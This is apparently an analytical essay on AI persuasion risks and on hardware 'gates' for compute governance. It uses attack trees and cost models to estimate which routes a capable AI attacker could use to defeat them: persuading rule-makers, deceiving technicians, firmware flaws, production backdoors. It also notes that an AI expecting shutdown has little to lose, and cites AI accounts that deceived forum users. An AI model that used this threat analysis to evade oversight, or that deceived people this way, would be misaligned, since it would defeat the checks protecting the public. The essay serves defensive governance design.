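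Conversations with AI move voters, at least in experiments. Before the 2024 American election, researchers had people chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported one of the candidates. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

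AI can also persuade people with false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI substantially raised belief as well as lowering it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the AI to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Those safeguards protect the public from someone misusing a well-behaved model, but not from an attacker that is the model itself or has removed its restrictions.

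Outside experiments, the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Persuading 100,000 voters would therefore cost $4.8 to $7.5 million with AI, instead of $10 million. RAND allows $10 million for a routine state operation, so a state could already have afforded to do this through traditional campaigning.

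The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger and messier test. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied. Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion isn't visible in the real world. The election result supports that only weakly, because advertisements aren't conversations and much else affects an election. The low reply rate is better evidence, because AI persuades best in conversation and hardly anyone would start one.

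AI may reach the people who write a gate's rules more easily than it reaches the public. A treaty body might have a few dozen members, all of whom read briefings that staff use AI to write, on technical questions the members can't check themselves. Because the members already read AI-written text, its influence on them depends only on whether they accept it.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

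Careful signers and an attentive public might resist persuasion by a level 4 AI if the best possible persuader is only slightly better than today's AI. If there is no such limit, human approval offers little protection against a level 4 AI.

Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that persuasion has a ceiling. World-class debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and random members of the public by 4.7, so a lifetime of skill added only 3.6 points. Extra information also has diminishing benefits. Conversations with 37 factual claims moved opinion 4.2 points more than those with about 12. If each further tripling added about the same, doubling AI's effect of 13 points would take more than 1,000 claims, or over 80 a minute in a 14-minute chat, which is faster than anyone can read. People's attention is limited however clever the message is, and many important facts about them, such as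 whom they trust, change slowly.

The opposing case begins with the narrow scope of the experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts deception, relationship-building and shaping whole social movements as persuasion, and none of these fits into one short chat. Linch mentions a covert experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI accounts invented personal histories, including one as a victim of rape. These accounts did better than about 98% of human users at changing minds, whereas OpenAI's own test of the same model's written arguments had put it at about the 78th percentile. Models trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than others, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. The models Hackenburg and colleagues tested were also no longer the strongest by December 2026.

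Cult leaders, fraudsters and spies have talked ordinary people into ruinous acts over months or years, so the limit of human persuasion is far above 13 points on an opinion scale. Those persuaders couldn't give thousands of targets that much attention at once, but an AI can. A limit on what one message can achieve would therefore not imply a limit on what a long campaign can achieve against a few chosen people.

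Overall, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense, giving more weight to AI's modest effects in the world than to experiments. That would be about level 1. The experiments support level 2 for short text conversations about policy. Nobody has evidence about level 4, and the case for a ceiling there relies on extrapolating from much weaker persuaders.

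### Moving decisions away from small groups

Proponents respond to claim C4, that people can be manipulated, by leaving fewer decisions to individuals and small groups. A gate has no duty officer who could be bribed, and people would decide only what the rule is, under the voting procedure in a meta-contract.

That removes many targets. A data centre might run thousands of jobs a day, and a human approver who errs once in 10,000 decisions would let a bad job through every few days. If a rule changes only once a year, an attacker gets one chance a year to influence it, in public and with time for opponents to reply.

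A large vote is very safe while the attacker can persuade fewer than half the members, but almost useless once it can persuade more than half. Suppose a bad proposal needs a majority of a 101-member assembly, and the attacker has a 0.4 probability of persuading each member independently. The proposal passes about 2% of the time, compared with nearly 10% if it needs five signatures out of seven. If the probability rises to 0.6, the proposal passes 98% of the time in the assembly but only 42% of the time with the seven signers. Members who read the same news and use the same AI models won't judge independently, so the real figures would be less extreme.

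Designers could require both a public vote and the signatures of officials from rival blocs for a change. They could also rule out some changes entirely, so that no one could make them by persuading the rule-makers. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal fallback version of the rules that no later update could revoke, partly because whoever controls the updates could impose excessive restrictions on everyone else's chips. The drawback is that rule-makers couldn't correct their mistakes in the permanent part, and engineers couldn't patch a security flaw there without the users' cooperation.

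### Which people give way first

A level 2 AI that can act through hired or deceived people should be able to get past individual technicians, contractors and inspectors. Human fraudsters already do this, and a level 2 AI can also persistently target every staff member with a personal approach. Where one person can grant access alone, a level 1 attacker may be enough. Requiring staff to work in pairs and follow strict procedures means an attacker needs more capability, but an owner who wants to cheat can order both people to cooperate.

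Winning over five of seven signers from rival blocs, or several factory overseers at once, takes capability closer to level 3. An intelligence service might manage it over many years with money, threats and planted staff, especially if the same signers stay in their posts. A level 2 AI could do it sooner if the signers share a weak point, which in late 2026 is most likely to be an AI adviser they all use.

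Only a level 4 AI could plausibly persuade independent, well-trained signers quickly and by argument alone, or talk an alert public out of a rule it wants to keep. Even that AI would fail if there is a low limit to how persuasive anything can be. Rules are easier to loosen when officials and voters are not paying attention, and lobbyists have often managed it without AI.

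## How the layers combine

A gate's strength depends on which layers an attacker must defeat together and which ones offer an alternative route. An attacker who persuades one technician can get into a server room but must still open a sealed casing, while one who persuades the people who write the rules doesn't need to defeat any other layer.

### The easiest route and its hardest layer

Security engineers draw such arrangements as attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and single steps at the bottom. The attacker must complete every branch below an AND node but only one branch below an OR node. According to *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015), the security specialist Bruce Schneier described how to work out an attack's requirements from the bottom of the tree up.

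Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *ATM*, use the example of a break-in to the database of a satellite's ground station. The attacker has to get a password by phishing, log in with it, and then exploit either a configuration mistake or a software flaw. Suppose phishing and logging in take level 1 skill, the configuration mistake takes level 2 and the software flaw takes level 3. The break-in then takes level 2, because the attacker will choose the configuration mistake. The same rule for a gate is:

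required level = minimum over routes of (maximum over the layers on each route)

The maximum skill level among a route's steps is the right measure of the skill it requires, because using a skill doesn't use it up. An AI that can open a casing at level 3 can also manage a level 1 step on the same route. Money runs out, so Nicoletti and colleagues add up the costs of the steps. They also add up the times if the steps must happen in sequence, but count only the longest if they can happen in parallel. Thousands of copies of an AI could prepare many steps at once, which would save time even if no step became easier.

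Every route requires physical reach as well as capability. An AI's capability level differs between fields, so it has to meet each layer's requirement separately.

The table applies the rule to one goal, a large training run that the gate forbids. The ordinary build has commercial production, complicated firmware and no registry of old chips. The strongest build has the best protections proposed for each layer. "Closed" means no capability level is enough to achieve the goal.

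| Route | Layers | Ordinary build | Strongest build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy a loosely written rule | Logic | Level 1, data only | Closed, if the rule is as simple as a cap on operations |
| Exploit a firmware flaw | Device | Level 2, data only | Closed, if proofs cover all the firmware |
| Open casings with technicians' help | People, device | Level 2, through people | Level 3, through people |
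| Plant a backdoor | Production | Level 2, through people (data only for an AI on the design team) | Level 3, through people |
| Win the signatures for an update | People | Level 2, through people | Level 3, through people |
| Gather ungated chips | Coverage | Level 2, through people | Level 3, through people |
| Have ungated chips made | Coverage | Level 2, through people | Level 3, through people |

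The last two entries in the final column are the least certain, because no government has yet run a registry and inspections of this kind.

In the ordinary build, a level 1 attacker who can only send data gets past the loosely written rule. If the overseers replace that rule with a plain cap on operations, the attacker must be at level 2. If engineers then prove the firmware correct and don't let AI design the gate unchecked, the attacker must still be at level 2 but also needs people. Five routes remain at that level. Strengthening four of them leaves the scheme at level 2, and only strengthening the fifth raises it to level 3.

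A plain cap still leaves a lot unregulated. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, so a cap of 10^26 operations would allow most fine-tuning. Better gates also can't stop an attacker who only wants to run an existing open model, because the attacker can rent ungated chips, which takes level 1 and no physical reach in either build.

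### What a second lock adds

Critics who make the weakest-link argument are right that a very strong casing gives no extra protection if the attacker can win over the signers more easily. But a gate with one weak route can still be useful. Closing the data-only routes stops an AI that can't recruit anyone, and forces other attackers to involve people who may talk.

Proponents often answer with defence in depth, which puts several protections in the attacker's way but helps only on the route where the designers add them. Even there, a second casing as strong as the first doesn't raise the capability level an attacker needs, although it does raise the cost and lower the chance of success. An attacker with an independent 50% chance of getting through each of three casings has a 12.5% chance of getting through all three. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025)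 suggests also having the protections check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study them one at a time.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. A block's usage allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. The block stops its part of the chip whenever its allowance is zero. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

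Attackers usually need to succeed only once, but Petrie's design requires them to succeed many times because they have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If an attacker must defeat 10,000 blocks and has a 99.9% chance with each, the chance of defeating them all is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

That calculation fails if the blocks share a weakness. A stolen licensing key would unlock them all, as would a logical flaw in a design they all use. Petrie therefore proposes several types of block that use different cryptography, including some that use none. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for protection against physical attacks, and notes that they would be exposed across the whole chip. A casing around the chip would help with that exposure, so the blocks and the casing work better together.

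### From one device to 10,000

An attacker who defeats one device may have to repeat the attack many times, depending on the goal. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing a model may take only one compromised device. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a few would be enough to fine-tune or run a model against the rules on a small scale. A few compromised devices might also defeat a limit on cluster size by passing results between clusters that the rule keeps apart.

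Forbidden training takes far more chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips over 56 days, and Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and that a backdoor is the more serious danger because it can affect a whole production run. The cost of tampering depends on how much of the work AI can do.

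Let F be the fixed cost of finding an attack, c the cost of repeating it on each device and n the number of devices. As before, q is the chance of getting caught, L the resulting loss and G the value of success. The attack pays only if:

F + cn + qL < G

Suppose finding an attack on a casing costs $60 million, including $50 million for experts. Repeating it costs $20,000 per device, of which $5,000 goes to experts and the rest to technicians, equipment and ruined chips. The attacker has a 25% chance of getting caught and would then lose $400 million. AI cuts the cost of expert labour by 90%, to $5 million for finding the attack and $500 per device. These figures are all invented to illustrate which costs matter.

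| | Steal a model (1 device) | Train a model (10,000 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the attacker | $150 million | $300 million |
| Total cost with human experts | $160 million | $360 million |
| Total cost with AI | $115 million | $270 million |
| Total cost with AI, after adding random inspections | $115 million | $570 million |

Both attacks are profitable with AI but not with human experts, even though the technicians and equipment cost the same in either case. In the last row, inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 devices and recognise any tampering. They will almost certainly catch someone who has altered 10,000 devices, which raises the expected penalty from $100 million to $400 million, but they have only a 0.1% chance of examining the thief's single device.

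Inspections can therefore restore deterrence against forbidden training but not against theft. The best protection for a valuable model is to keep it where a thief can't reach any device, such as in the secure data centres that RAND designed for running finished models.

Designers can also raise the part of c that AI can't reduce. In the training example, each freed chip is worth $30,000. If defeating a casing costs more than that in technicians' time, equipment and ruined chips, the attack loses money at any scale, even if expert advice is free. This protection would last until robots could replace the technicians.

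A firmware flaw is much worse for the defender because c is close to zero. If finding one also cost $60 million, an attacker with human experts could free all 10,000 chips for a total of $160 million, including the expected penalty. That is well below the chips' $300 million value, and inspectors might find no trace. Against large-scale attacks, proving the firmware correct is worth more than improving the casing further.

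The cost of training on scattered ungated chips also limits how much stronger gates can deter an attacker, who will use those chips instead once defeating the gates costs more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1, spread over many sites, would cost about $441 million. A run of 10^26 operations would cost several billion dollars, more than the whole budget of an OC5 operation.

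Spreading the chips out also gives investigators more places to find them. If there are 50 sites and investigators have a 5% chance of discovering each, they have a 92% chance of discovering at least one, and evidence from one site may expose the rest. However, newer methods let training continue when some sites drop out, so inspectors would need to coordinate their visits. The United States and Russia set a precedent for regular visits between rivals by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

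### Who can be deterred

Petrie and Aarne divide adversaries into covert ones, who will break a rule only if they expect to get away with it, and overt ones, who don't mind if everyone knows. The American think tank CNAS (2024) similarly distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings.

A firm under domestic regulation is a covert adversary and the easiest to deter, because it has customers and executives to lose and any employee might report it. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating firm to rely on a few trusted staff. It would look for flaws it could plausibly deny knowing about, or tamper with only as many devices as it could report lost. It might still manage a theft or a small violation, but freeing 10,000 chips would involve too many people.

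A state that secretly breaks a treaty can assign hundreds of specialists to the job, and it may have helped to design the gate. What it stands to lose is the treaty itself. In the model in *International Security Applications*, keeping the treaty is worth 1 and winning an AI race is worth U. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, cheating is irrational when:

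U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With the values given earlier (U = 1.5 and d = 0.1), the limit on w is roughly 75%, but it falls to 56% if winning is worth 2. A gate that enforces the rules can also make cheating more tempting than one that only reports violations, because a state that finds a reliable way past it gains an advantage while its rivals' chips remain restricted. This raises w. AI increases the danger if it helps one state find a firmware flaw that works on all its chips at once.

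States may abandon a gate even if nobody has beaten it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that suspicion of cheating alone could undermine verification. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals inspect them, but they would lose the income from running AI models and the ability to train new ones.

Getting caught doesn't deter a state that breaks the treaty openly. It has already accepted whatever retaliation it expects, so the gate can only make the attack slower and more expensive. Ansari proposes that hardware should make cheating cost more than complying for firms and non-state groups, and should leave evidence when states tamper with it. That standard is suited to stopping a state that wants to cheat in secret. Against an open violator, the device has to disable itself before the attacker gets control, and Petrie and Aarne expect that such a state might assign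 thousands of experts to keep the device from doing so.

An AI may have even less to lose. If it expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it anyway, that threat adds almost nothing to L. It may also be spending stolen money, in which case a high price matters only if it can't raise enough. Deterrence can still work on the people the AI needs. A technician or supplier who knows about the plan risks prison, but a technician who thinks the job is routine maintenance has no reason to be afraid. Defenders facing such an AI have to rely on closed routes and limits on its physical reach.

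### When defenders have the same AI

Defenders can use AI of the same capability level, and it helps most in layers where someone can check its work without trusting it. A proof that the firmware is correct can be checked this way, and it remains valid when attackers get better AI. Logic and firmware therefore gain the most, especially if the rules are simple.

Next, in production, AI can help with proofs about the design and with equivalence checking. It could also compare detailed images of finished chips with the design, although people or machines would still have to take the chips apart. An AI inspector's report that a chip looks normal has no proof attached, so defenders would have to test the inspector on deliberately altered chips and compare its answers with those of unrelated models.

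Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI write the software that checks what chips are doing, and using at least as much computing power to have other AIs check that software for mistakes. Current monitoring needs improvement. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are secret training runs, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the secret runs and 95% of the other jobs. It will flag 95 secret runs and 495 harmless jobs. Human inspectors might not have time to investigate all 590, but AI could do much of that work if the owners gave it access.

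For coverage, Petrie and colleagues expect intelligence agencies with AI support to find stockpiles of ungated chips before their owners can do real harm. That is plausible for large clusters, but AI can't add a gate to an old chip that nobody has found.

Casings gain less, because defenders also have to build them and test them in a laboratory. An attacker can buy a finished device and wait for better AI, while the defender can't easily strengthen a casing already in use. Replacing chips every two or three years would limit the attacker's advantage, because attackers would have to start again with each new design. This would work only if owners also gave up the old chips.

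The people layer probably gains least from AI. AI could warn a signer about a suspicious request or check an update against its stated purpose. But the signers would need their own way to confirm an urgent request, and AI advisers from different developers so that the advisers don't share a weakness.
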